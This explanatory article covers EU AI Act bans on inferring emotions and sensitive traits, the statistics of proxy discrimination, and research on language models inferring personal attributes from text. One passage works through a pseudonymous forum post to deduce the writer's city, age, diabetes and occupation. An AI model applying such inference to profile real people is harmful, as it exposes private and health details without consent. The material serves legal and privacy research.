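# Bans on AI inputs and inference from permitted proxies

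## Rules that ban an input and rules that ban an inference

Some laws ban artificial intelligence (AI) systems from using certain data, such as faces, voices, race or sex. Others ban using AI to draw certain conclusions or produce certain results, whatever data it uses. A ban on data is simpler to write, but it may not work if a model can get the same information from the data it is still allowed to use.

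The European Union's AI Act prohibits call centres from using AI to detect an employee's anger from their voice or face. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the ban as not covering software that detects anger in the employee's written messages. With either kind of software, if it works, the employer learns that the employee is angry.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

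Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices and has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Point (f) forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, unless the system is intended "for medical or safety reasons".

These words do not mention faces, voices or any other data, so on their own they would forbid a conclusion however the employer reached it. The limit to biometric data comes from Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as an AI system whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" and which does this "on the basis of their biometric data". Article 5(1)(f) does not use the defined term, but the European Commission reads the definition into it. In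 its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* of 4 February 2025, the Commission explains that the Act's other rules on emotion recognition use the term, so for consistency the ban should have a similar scope.

Recital 44, the part of the preamble that explains the ban, gives this reading reasonable support because it refers to systems that infer emotions from biometric data. Genesys' *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis*, a help page from a maker of call-centre software, relies on it. But the lawmakers could have used a defined term and chose broader wording. Most of the recital's reasons also apply about as well to an employee's emails as to the employee's voice. It cites doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the imbalance of power between employers and employees. The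 guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur points out, so a court could still apply Article 5(1)(f) as written.

The definition covers both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban. The Commission is less consistent, and in one paragraph treats the ban as covering both. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers a system that uses an employee's voice to predict that they are about to resign.

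On the Commission's reading, whether the rule applies depends on what counts as biometric data. Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines it as "personal data resulting from specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. EU data protection law also requires that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act drops that condition, so voice data can count even if the software cannot identify the speaker.

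The European Commission's list of characteristics that yield biometric data includes the face, voice, gestures, posture, gait, heartbeat, brain signals and keystrokes, meaning the manner in which someone types. The Commission's guidelines say the ban does not cover software that analyses the content or sentiment of written text "to define the style or the tone of a certain article". A message in which an employee complains to a colleague is not quite the same as an article, but the guidelines also exclude, in general terms, any inference of emotion that does not rest on biometric data, and that exclusion covers such messages.

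One chat message can thus carry both kinds of data. An employer may not use software that infers irritation from the speed and pressure of an employee's typing, but this provision does not forbid software that infers it from the words. Data protection law and the Act's separate requirements for AI in employment may still apply.

The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, so the ban protects job applicants, contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It does not protect customers, so the same call centre may use voice analysis to find out which callers are angry. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) put this use in the Act's "high-risk" category, where systems are allowed but subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight. The centre must also tell callers that the system is running, as the European Commission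 (2026) explains in its July guidelines on transparency.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. In the European Commission's view, therapeutic use means the use of a medical device that carries the EU's conformity mark, and safety means the protection of life and health, not of property against theft or fraud. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an employee with autism. General monitoring of stress is illegal, and so is monitoring staff for burnout or depression, even if the purpose sounds medical. An employer may measure anxiety or boredom only where a stressed or distracted worker would pose a specific danger, for example when handling dangerous machines or chemicals, and may not reuse the data to judge that person's performance. The ban does not cover systems that detect fatigue or pain, such as one that warns a drowsy driver, because the Act treats these as physical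 states.

The guidelines also allow one use that the Act does not mention. A call centre may analyse employees' emotions for their personal training if the results do not reach people responsible for human resources and do not affect the working relationship.

### When a call becomes a transcript

Many call centres can use a speech recogniser to turn a recorded call into a transcript, and a second program to score the transcript for anger. The February 2025 guidelines do not settle whether an employer may do this to employees. They apply the ban to voice but not to written text, and do not address text that began as voice. They forbid a tool that monitors a team's emotional tone from the voices and images in its video calls, but do not cover the same tool working from the minutes. The 2026 draft on high-risk systems changes "written text" to "typed text" and adds stylometry, the measurement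 of writing style, to the example. Its passages on biometric data and emotion recognition do not address transcripts either.

Companies disagree about how to fill the gap. Genesys, which sells sentiment analysis, holds that its product falls outside the restriction because it works on the language used in an interaction. *Hot Take*, from the emotion-AI company Blueskeye, argues that a transcript is biometric data. On that view, automatic note-taking would remain low-risk because it draws no conclusion about anyone's emotions, but sentiment analysis of a transcript would become high-risk, and illegal if an employer used it on staff.

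The wording of Article 3(34) gives some support to Blueskeye's position, because a transcript results from technical processing of a voice, and the voice is on the Commission's list. But the Commission describes behavioural biometrics as capturing the distinctive way a person moves, types or speaks. A speech recogniser discards most of that, including pitch, volume and tempo, and keeps the words, which would be the same if the employee had typed them. If every product of speech recognition were biometric data, every dictated letter would be too. A plain transcript therefore probably counts as text.

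Transcripts are harder to classify when they record more than words, such as pauses, interruptions or a note that the speaker was shouting. The Commission says that a raised voice and whispering are voice characteristics covered by the rules when someone uses them to infer emotion, and writing "shouting" in brackets should not change that. It can also be hard to decide where the system begins. If one product takes in audio and produces an anger score, with a transcript as a step in between, a regulator could reasonably treat the whole product as inferring emotion from voice. That argument is weaker if the employer buys the transcription and the scoring from different companies, although the employee is no better off.

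Regulators have so far said little to settle the matter. According to Inside Privacy's *Spain's Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI-Based Voice Transcription*, the Spanish data protection authority expects organisations to check whether a transcription tool also infers emotions or other sensitive characteristics from voice data, and warns that the AI Act may in some cases prohibit tools that do. This guidance concerns tools that detect emotion from the voice alongside transcription, and leaves open how the rules treat emotion inferred from the words alone.

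CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* lists the labels these products offer, including sentiment, frustration, tone, stress and empathy, and warns buyers that the labels are not interchangeable. A manager who sees a "frustration" score on a dashboard may not know whether it came from the words or from the pitch of the voice, and under the Commission's reading, the score's legality can depend on which it was.

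### Sorting people by politics, religion or sexual orientation

Article 5(1)(g) has the same structure, but its own text limits it to biometric data. It forbids systems that sort individual people "based on their biometric data" in order to work out any of a closed list of characteristics: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. It applies everywhere, whereas the ban on inferring emotions applies only at work and in education.

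The provision applies only when a system takes biometric data as its input and produces a listed sensitive characteristic as its output. The European Commission describes the neighbouring high-risk category in the same terms. The provision does not cover a system that infers gender from the way a customer types, because gender is not on the list, even though the input is biometric. It also does not cover a content-moderation tool that scans posts, although these may reveal political opinions, because posts are not biometric data.

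The European Commission's examples show that the ban can cover inferring a trait from one input but not from another. A platform may not infer its users' political orientation from their faces in the photos they upload. The guidelines exclude social media activity from biometric categorisation, so inferring the same orientation from what users post and follow is outside the ban. A system that claims to deduce religion from faces or tattoos is illegal, but sorting people by clothes or accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses", is not biometric categorisation, even though a cross around the neck is surely better evidence of religion than a face.

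| Conclusion | Data that brings a system within the ban | Data that leaves it outside |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's anger | Voice, face, posture, manner of typing | Wording of messages |
| A user's political opinions | Face in uploaded photos | Activity on social media |
| A person's religion | Face, tattoos | A scarf or a cross |

A practice that falls outside Article 5 can still be unlawful. Data protection rules on sensitive information, for instance, apply whether the information came from a face or a post.

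Article 5(1)(g) also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Commission's main reason is that developers may need to label images by group to check that a dataset represents all groups equally. A rule that kept such information from everyone would make that check impossible.

The European Union's amendments of July 2026 left points (f) and (g) of Article 5 unchanged. They added two prohibitions to that article, one on intimate images made with AI without consent and one on child sexual abuse material. They also rewrote the definition of a "safety component" and added two definitions on company size, but kept those of biometric data, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, notes, however, that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this kind by 16 months. Callers whose voices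 a company analyses for anger will therefore wait longer for those protections, while the ban that protects employees still applies.

### Inputs, proxies and capabilities

Comparing these rules with rules about other kinds of data requires three terms. A *feature* is one piece of information given to a model, such as a postcode, an age or a word in a résumé. A *modality* is a kind of input, such as face images, voice, text or location records. One modality can supply thousands of features. A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic whose use a law restricts, such as race, sex, religion or health.

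A *proxy* is a permitted feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute or another banned input. Postcode is the textbook example, because it is a good indicator of race in a segregated city. In the call centre, the wording of an employee's messages may be a proxy for the tone of voice that the employer is not allowed to analyse. A feature can be a proxy even if it is sometimes inaccurate and nobody chose it for that purpose.

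An *input-based rule*, such as a law requiring lenders to leave race out of a credit model, forbids or restricts the use of a named feature or modality. A *capability-based rule* forbids or restricts what a system can do or infer, or what someone uses it to infer, whatever the data. Article 5(1)(f) would be a capability-based rule if a court read it without the definition in Article 3(39). As the Commission reads it, it mixes the two types, because it restricts drawing a particular conclusion, but only from certain modalities. This is narrower than an outright ban on voice data, since a call centre may still record its employees and transcribe what they say. But as with an input-based rule, someone who wants the conclusion can look for a proxy.

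The text of a law alone can't show how serious that weakness is, because this depends partly on whether the information remains in the data after the banned input is removed. In the call centre example, it depends on whether angry employees write differently from calm ones, and by how much. Researchers can measure that difference, and how accurately software can infer emotion from text, before anyone builds a product.

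A model does not necessarily use information that is present in its inputs. Suppose the call centre trains a model on employees' messages to predict who will resign. The messages may contain ample evidence of anger, but the model may ignore it because length of service predicts resignations better. Or the model may give angry wording a great deal of weight, although nobody asked for an anger detector and no part of the system is labelled as one. Telling these cases apart requires testing what the model does, since the evidence of anger is present in both.

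Lawmakers could add text to the list of banned inputs, but this would also forbid many harmless uses of text. They could instead ban the inference itself, or allow it and check whether the system's results differ between groups of people. The choice depends partly on evidence about proxies, since a ban on inputs does little good if a permitted proxy works just as well. It also depends on how easily each rule can be enforced. An inspector can find out fairly easily whether a microphone feeds an emotion detector, but it is much harder to find out what a general-purpose language model has inferred from an employee's emails and whether a manager acted on it.

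## How a removed attribute survives in the remaining data

A bank that deletes race from its loan records still has its applicants' postcodes, incomes, employers and repayment histories. In a segregated city, several of these correlate with race. Computer scientists call this *redundant encoding*, meaning that several features contain the same information, so deleting one feature does not remove the information. Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021) note in slides for a Stanford course that a sensitive attribute often correlates with many features, which together can predict the group accurately.

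### How weak signals add up

Suppose 20% of people have a protected attribute, so the odds that a randomly chosen person has it are 1 to 4. The data set omits the attribute but contains eight yes-or-no features, each present in two thirds of people with the attribute and one third of people without it. One such feature is weak evidence on its own. Its presence doubles the odds, because it is twice as common among people with the attribute, and its absence halves them.

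If the features are independent within each group, so that one does not help to predict another, these effects multiply. For a person with all eight features, the odds are ¼ × 2⁸, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If a law banned one of the eight, the other seven would still give odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. Lawmakers would have to ban six features to reduce the odds to even for a person with both remaining features.

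Mixed evidence is much less informative. A person with five of the features and without the other three has odds of ¼ × 2⁵ ÷ 2³, or 1 to 1. The probability that this person has the attribute is therefore 50%, well above the original 20% but no better than a coin toss. Fewer than 1% of people have all eight features. If a firm flagged everyone with six or more, then among 1,000 people it would flag about 94 of the 200 who have the attribute and 16 of the 800 who do not. Most of the people it flagged would have the attribute, but it would miss more than half of the group.

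The number of features is a poor guide to how much a data set reveals, because some features repeat others. A postcode, a district name and a school catchment area may all record roughly the same fact. If the eight features were perfect copies of one signal, the first would raise the odds from 1:4 (20%) to 1:2 (33%), and the other seven would add nothing. But copies make the information harder to delete, because a law could ban any seven of them and the estimate would stay at 33%.

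### Why a model uses an attribute it never receives

Evidence about an attribute affects people only if the model uses it. Although the bank's model is meant only to predict defaults, the most accurate prediction generally includes a guess at the applicant's race, for purely arithmetical reasons.

Let Y be the outcome, here 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Let A be the banned attribute, with possible values a, and let X be the features that the bank may still use. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is E[Y|X], the average outcome among people with the features X. Those people differ in A, so their average is a weighted average over the values of A:

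E[Y|X] = Σₐ E[Y|X,a] · P(a|X)

E[Y|X,a] is the expected outcome for someone with features X and attribute value a. P(a|X) is the probability that someone with features X has that value, which is what a system built for attribute inference would estimate. A bank doesn't have to estimate it separately. When the bank calculates the past default rate for each combination of permitted features, it already weights the expected outcomes by P(a|X), because that is the proportion of people with those features who have attribute value a. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses the formula to show that an insurance price can depend on a protected attribute the insurer has left out.

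A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a minority group makes up 20% of a bank's applicants. In the past 20% of minority borrowers defaulted and 10% of the others did, and within each group it made no difference where people lived. The bank deletes group membership and keeps one feature, which records whether the applicant's postcode is in the north or the south of the city. One fifth of applicants live in the north. The minority makes up 80% of northern applicants and 5% of southern ones. The best predictions are then:

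- North: 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 10% = 18%
- South: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10% = 10.5%

Living in the north does not make anyone more likely to default, but the model rates northerners 7.5 percentage points riskier because more of them belong to the minority, which has a higher default rate. The model therefore gets many individuals wrong. A northern applicant from the majority gets a prediction of 18% instead of 10%, and a southern applicant from the minority gets 10.5% instead of 20%. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes models as effectively reconstructing the forbidden attribute from neutral features, which is a little too strong for this case.

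Because of these errors, deleting the attribute has some effect. Suppose the bank rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. A model with access to group membership would reject every minority applicant and nobody else. A model without it would reject everyone in the north, including 80% of minority applicants and 5% of the others. The gap in rejection rates would fall from 100 percentage points to 75.

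In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue that critics of deletion have overlooked this kind of gain. A cut-off can turn a modest difference in risk into a much larger difference in decisions, as it does here, where default rates differ by only 10 points. They show that this can easily happen when logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, includes the protected attribute. In tests on several data sets, models without the attribute were often fairer and almost as accurate. They found the same for a model that a European employment programme had used to assign unemployed people to job training.

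This is consistent with the usual view that deletion is not enough. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls deletion "generally insufficient" because features such as location remain. In the example, deletion closes a quarter of the gap, and it would close less if the bank had better data. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that any sufficiently accurate model reproduces whatever association exists between the protected attribute and the outcome it predicts.

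The attribute A affects the prediction only if X carries information about A and A improves the prediction for people with the same X. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which only the first condition holds. One feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute, so an insurer could infer the attribute fairly well. But expected claims depend only on a different feature, and once the insurer has that feature, neither the attribute nor its correlate makes the price more accurate. E[Y|X,a] is the same for every a, so the weights P(a|X) don't affect the prediction.

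An insurer can also deliberately break the link between X and the attribute by replacing P(a|X) with the attribute's overall frequency, P(a). *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the result a discrimination-free price. In the loan example, this method would give every applicant 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 10%, or 12%, wherever they lived. But the bank needs E[Y|X,a] for this calculation, which it cannot estimate without some data on group membership.

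### The linear version

Statisticians have long known the same effect in linear models as omitted-variable bias. Let P be 1 for a northern applicant and 0 for a southern one, let A be 1 for a member of the minority and 0 for anyone else, and suppose that

Y = β₀ + β₁P + γA + error.

Here β₁ is the effect of living in the north within each group, and γ is the difference in default rates between the groups. Because A correlates with P, it has its own linear approximation, A = α₀ + δP + remainder, where δ is the difference between the minority's share of northern and of southern applicants. Substituting this into the first equation gives the coefficient on P when the bank leaves A out:

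β₁ + γδ

In the example, β₁ is zero, γ is 10 percentage points and δ is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The coefficient is therefore 7.5 points, the difference between 18% and 10.5%. With many permitted features, each feature's coefficient includes a share of γ that depends on the feature's weight in the best linear prediction of A. The attribute's influence can then spread over dozens of small coefficients, none of which looks suspicious.

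Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, analysed contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores in this way. An auditor can also use the algebra to test a suspected proxy, by putting A back into the model and looking at the proxy's coefficient. In the loan example the coefficient drops from 7.5 points to zero, so the postcode was only a proxy for group membership. If β₁ had been 7.5 points and γ zero, the coefficient would not have changed.

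The test can mislead, as *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) shows with an example of two identical features that both predict the outcome perfectly. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large coefficients, gives either feature a coefficient of 1 if it is alone in the model and gives each 0.5 if both are present. An auditor would therefore conclude that whichever feature they started with was a proxy for the other. The auditor needs knowledge from outside the data to decide which feature is the proxy.

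Auditors must also judge whether a drop in the coefficient is larger than chance would produce. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows that, for pricing algorithms, the standard formula overstates the uncertainty about the size of the drop. The regressions with and without the attribute use the same list of prices, so their coefficients tend to move together, but the formula treats the two regressions as independent.

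Huang and Hooker applied both versions to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The standard formula flagged none. The corrected one found a statistically significant shift at all 34, and at 16 the shift was also above a separate threshold for practical importance. The data described zip codes, not individual drivers, and relied on estimates of the protected attribute, so the results are better evidence about the formula than about any one insurer. The mistake in the standard formula could still matter in practice, because Colorado and New York require insurers to test for discrimination, and Huang and Hooker say the statistics these states specify include one for proxy discrimination.

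### What a model cannot recover

No method of analysis can extract more information about A than X contains. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality, which holds for any calculation f:

I(A; f(X)) ≤ I(A; X)

I stands for mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. A more powerful model may get closer to this limit but cannot pass it. In the example of the eight signals, nobody with only those signals can do better than 50% for a person with five of them, however much computing power they use.

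If X is independent of A, P(a|X) is the same for everyone and the ban works. In the loan example, this would happen if the minority made up 20% of applicants in both halves of the city, and both predictions would then be 12%. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) require that under any sensible definition of proxy use, a model cannot be using a proxy for the protected attribute if its inputs are independent of that attribute.

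However, the independence has to hold for the features in combination. Tschantz describes a feature that is useless without a second one. Suppose one column records a coin toss for each person, and another records whether the toss matches the person's protected attribute, coded as heads or tails. With a fair coin, neither column alone reveals anything about the attribute, but together they reveal it exactly. In a more realistic case, the language someone speaks at home is much better evidence that they are an immigrant if the data also show which country they live in. A regulator who checked permitted features one at a time could approve them all and still leave the attribute in the data.

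A model may also fail to recover an attribute that can be inferred from the data. If the attribute depends on the product of two numbers, a model that can only add up weighted features will recover it much less easily than one that can multiply them. How accurately the attribute can be inferred also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to the attribute across Georgia but strongly related to it in Atlanta, where most of the system's users live. A test on the whole state would therefore miss the proxy.

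Firms can raise the limit by collecting more data, but more data can also make a proxy less useful. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the example of sex and car insurance. Sex predicts claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to measure. An insurer barred from using sex will therefore benefit from proxies for it. If the insurer records sudden braking, it measures care more directly, and both sex and its proxies become less useful for predicting claims. In the averaging formula, the new data may sharpen P(a|X) while making E[Y|X,a] depend less on a.

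Collecting other data does not make a banned attribute irrelevant when the attribute itself causes the outcome being predicted. The gene for Huntington's disease almost completely determines who will develop it, so it remains useful to an insurer whatever else the insurer measures. If a law forbids the use of genetic tests, a model can still improve its predictions by using family history or visits to a support group's website. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when a banned trait has predictive power that permitted data cannot capture more directly. Their claim is convincing for a firm with large amounts of personal data, but too strong for one with only a few features that are barely related to the trait.

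### What counts as a proxy

Suppose the bank adopts the north–south model and rejects every applicant from the north. Scholars would disagree about whether this is proxy discrimination because they define the term differently.

In US law, a neutral-looking practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz call such a practice proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because of that impact. The firm need not intend this or even know about it.

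They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to come from families with these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mainly on African Americans. Membership would lose its predictive value if the model included the genetic information, but probably not if it included race.

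Tschantz distinguishes a feature's *capacity* to act as a proxy, meaning how well it predicts the protected attribute, from the model's *use* of the feature. For example, the call centre's messages may have the capacity to reveal anger even if the model that predicts resignations does not use that capacity.

A definition that requires both capacity and use can still cover too much. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia will use it, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when it bears directly on the disease. Tschantz therefore considers further conditions. One is that the capacity is the reason for the use, which is how Tschantz interprets Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Another is *substitution*, where the model uses the proxy because the protected attribute is unavailable. A third is that the decisions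 differ between groups. Tschantz does not choose one correct definition, and treats "proxy discrimination" as a name for a cluster of related concerns.

Datta and colleagues search inside the program for an intermediate calculation whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. The result and the attribute must each predict the other. Without that condition, almost any model with enough inputs would count, because its inputs taken together usually predict the attribute. Association and influence are both matters of degree, so someone has to set thresholds. Someone also has to judge whether a particular use is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity, since only unacceptable uses count as proxy discrimination. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, later adapted the approach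 to linear regression.

The three approaches lead to different conclusions if northerners default more often for a different reason. In the original example, they did so only because more of them belonged to the minority. Suppose instead that a factory in the north closed, and that 18% of northern borrowers and 10.5% of southern ones defaulted, with the same rates for the minority and the majority within each region. The bank would end up with the same model and reject the same people.

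Prince and Schwarcz would call the first model proxy discrimination. They would not call the second that, because after the factory closure the postcode predicts default just as well when the model also includes group membership. For Tschantz, both models have capacity and use, but the capacity is the reason for the use only in the first. Datta and colleagues' test gives the same result for both, because the program and the mix of applicants are the same. On their scale from 0 to 1, the association between a northern postcode and minority membership is about 0.32. Swapping an applicant's postcode for that of another applicant chosen at random would change the decision 32% of the time. Both models therefore contain proxy use if the test's thresholds are below those figures.

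Datta and colleagues give two more loan models, for a city with two mostly white and two mostly black zip codes. In the first, the bank approves applicants from one zip code of each kind, perhaps because both are suburbs. The bank uses zip code, which predicts race, but being in a suburb does not predict race. In the second, the bank sorts applicants by whether their zip code is mostly white, and hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and are less likely to accept. Approvals are then not associated with race, but the program still contains a calculation that predicts race and influences the decision.

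| Loan model | Prince and Schwarcz | Tschantz | Datta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the north, where more applicants belong to a group with more defaults | Proxy discrimination | Capacity and use, with capacity as the reason | Proxy use |
| Rejects the north, where a factory closed | Disparate impact only | Capacity and use, for another reason | Proxy use |
| Approves suburbs, both white and black | Not proxy discrimination | Capacity and use, but equal approval rates | No proxy use |
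| Favours white zip codes and hides it | Probably proxy discrimination, because the bank intends the harm | Capacity and use, but equal approval rates | Proxy use |

Datta and colleagues' method is the most useful against a disguised model, because comparing approval rates would not reveal the problem. But the method requires access to the program. Prince and Schwarcz's definition is a better measure of whether a ban on an input has failed, because it identifies cases in which a permitted feature substitutes for the banned one. For example, a ban on using race has failed if postcodes help a model predict only because of their link to race, but not if they help because a local factory closed.

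That definition is hard to apply, because the two northern models have identical code and make identical decisions. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know which borrowers belonged to the minority and which of them defaulted. If a law bans the bank from collecting data on race as well as using it in decisions, it can remove the evidence needed to check whether the ban works. Prince and Schwarcz therefore suggest allowing, or even requiring, firms that use predictive AI to collect such data.

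## Inferring personal attributes from text

A page of someone's writing contains hundreds of features, while a loan file may contain a few dozen, because any word, spelling or topic can carry information about the writer. Researchers used to infer personal attributes from text by training a separate program for each one, usually age or sex, on many labelled examples. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can guess many attributes at once without further training.

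### From a post to a profile

Suppose someone posts this on a forum under a pseudonym:

> Supertram was off again so I walked to my night shift on the ward, eating a breadcake on the way. Halfway up the hill my sensor started beeping and I had to sit on a wall with a carton of juice. I was in the first year to sit GCSEs and I'm too old for this, but the new boiler won't pay for itself.

Anyone can paste a post into a language model and ask it to guess the writer's age, sex, income, home town or health, even if the post states none of them. The model can use links in its training text between many of the post's words and other facts.

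The writer's location is the easiest attribute to infer. Supertram is Sheffield's tram network, and "breadcake" is a word for a bread roll in parts of Yorkshire. Age takes some arithmetic. GCSEs are exams that pupils in England take at about 16, and the first pupils sat them in 1988, so the writer was born in 1971 or 1972 and is 54 or 55 in late 2026.

A sensor that beeps shortly before someone needs juice is probably a glucose monitor, and a person who treats low blood sugar this way probably takes insulin for diabetes. The night shift on a ward suggests a nurse or healthcare assistant. The pay for those jobs is public, and the remark about the boiler suggests money is tight, so the model would probably guess a modest income. The post gives no direct evidence of the writer's sex, but most British nurses are women, so the model would probably answer "female".

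Some of these guesses deserve more confidence than others. The guess about location is more reliable because few people outside Sheffield have reason to complain about Supertram, whereas the guess about sex would be wrong for every male nurse. Other guesses have even less evidence behind them. In an example from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), a model comments on the "relatable and expressive tone" of a nostalgic post about films and predicts that the writer is female.

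Sensible reasoning can still rest on an unstated assumption. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a post that mentions an Industrial Area roundabout, the price of karak (a spiced tea) and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The paper suggests that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33. The age range assumes that the writer was at secondary school in 2010, but a seven-year-old could also have watched the games after school, and would be 23 in 2026.

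Disguising the most revealing word in the Sheffield post would achieve little. If the writer had put "the tram" instead of "Supertram", the post would still point to Sheffield, because "breadcake" suggests Yorkshire and Yorkshire has only one tram network. This is redundant encoding again, except that nobody can list the revealing features of a post in advance, as a regulator could for a loan file.

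### The Reddit study of 2023

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this ability in *Beyond Memorization*. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They read every profile themselves and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three ranked guesses at each attribute.

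The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the researchers' label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was right for 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location and 78.3% for age, where a guess within five years counted as right. It did worst on income, at 62.5%, but there were only 40 income labels.

The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. Labelling by hand took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile, while GPT-4 needed 5 to 20 seconds. A single query was roughly 40 to 150 times as fast as a person, and the rest of the speed-up came from running several queries at once. The savings matter more than the accuracy, because a patient human reader could already have drawn most of these conclusions. A firm would rarely have paid someone to read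 for 13 minutes per customer, but it can easily afford a few seconds of computing.

The 85.5% score covers only the labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" of, so it is not the chance that a model will discover a given person's income or age. There were 1,066 such labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight attributes and 520 people. For the rest, the comments did not contain enough information for a careful reader to be that certain. The comments also came from 381 Reddit forums that the researchers had chosen because people were likely to reveal personal details there.

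The labels are human inferences that nobody checked with the posters. If a labeller and a model both took an expressive male writer for a woman, the test would count the model's guess as right. The researchers checked one another's work on about a quarter of the data set. Where both labellers were reasonably certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those. This shows that the labels were consistent, but they could still be wrong if the labellers shared a stereotype.

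Guessing the most common answer can also produce a high score. If 70% of a forum's users are men, a program that always answers "male" is right 70% of the time. Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter profiles from a collection with equal numbers of men and women, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. GPT-4 inferred sex correctly for 90.2% of the profiles, far better than chance. The best specialised program in a 2018 competition had scored 82.2% on a different sample from the same source.

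A model could also do well because it saw the posts, or other posts by the same people, in training. To test this, the researchers gave models the first part of each of 720 longer comments and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced almost nothing except well-known jokes, links and quotations. Word-for-word recall is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a model might remember a fact about a prolific poster without remembering any one comment.

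### Newer tests on real people, invented people and transcripts

Researchers often test on invented people, because publishing real profiles with private details would harm the people they describe. One collection, SynthPAI, contains comments written by language models playing characters with assigned attributes. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on SynthPAI, and each inferred between 86% and 89% of the attributes correctly. Invented profiles may be easier than real ones, because the model that wrote the comments was given a description of its character.

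The same researchers also used comments from 208 real Reddit users who displayed their age and sex next to their usernames. They removed comments that stated either directly, leaving 93,591. The simplest method, which gave each user's whole history to GPT-4o, scored 92.1%, although seven histories were too long for it. The researchers' own method scored 84.6% and handled every user. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better. But a guessed age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and people who display their age and sex have little reason to hide them in their comments.

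Their method also cites the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a person's history. Given only those posts, a model got 51.9% of the attributes right, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. A coin toss would get sex right half the time, so the model must usually have given no answer when it saw random posts. The cited posts thus contained a lot of the information, but weaker clues elsewhere in the history must account for much of the gap between 51.9% and 84.6%.

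Transcripts are a harder test and closer to the call-centre case. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from more than 12,500 podcast speakers and asked models whether two speakers had the same sex, age group or accent. They measured the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate when the share of non-matching pairs a model accepts equals the share of matching pairs it rejects. Guessing would give 50%. Given about 200 words from one speaker and 20 utterances from the other, taken from different episodes, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 27% for accent, 38% for sex and 46% for age.

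These figures look much worse than the Reddit results, partly because the model had to judge two people at once. A model that identified each speaker's sex correctly 75% of the time, with independent mistakes, would be wrong about 38% of pairs. Podcast guests talking about their subject also reveal less about themselves than people on a relationship forum, and 200 words is a small sample. The labels were uncertain too, because they came from voice-analysis software. In a small check, human listeners agreed with the software on 98% of recordings for sex but only 64% for age, so errors in the labels may explain some of the failure on age.

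The models were somewhat better at recognising whether two transcripts came from the same person, and the two best had error rates of 25% to 29%. Shortening the unknown speaker's text from 200 words to 50 raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 29% to 35%. Removing the voice removes much information about a speaker, but some remains in the choice of words.

### What an assistant's message reveals about its user

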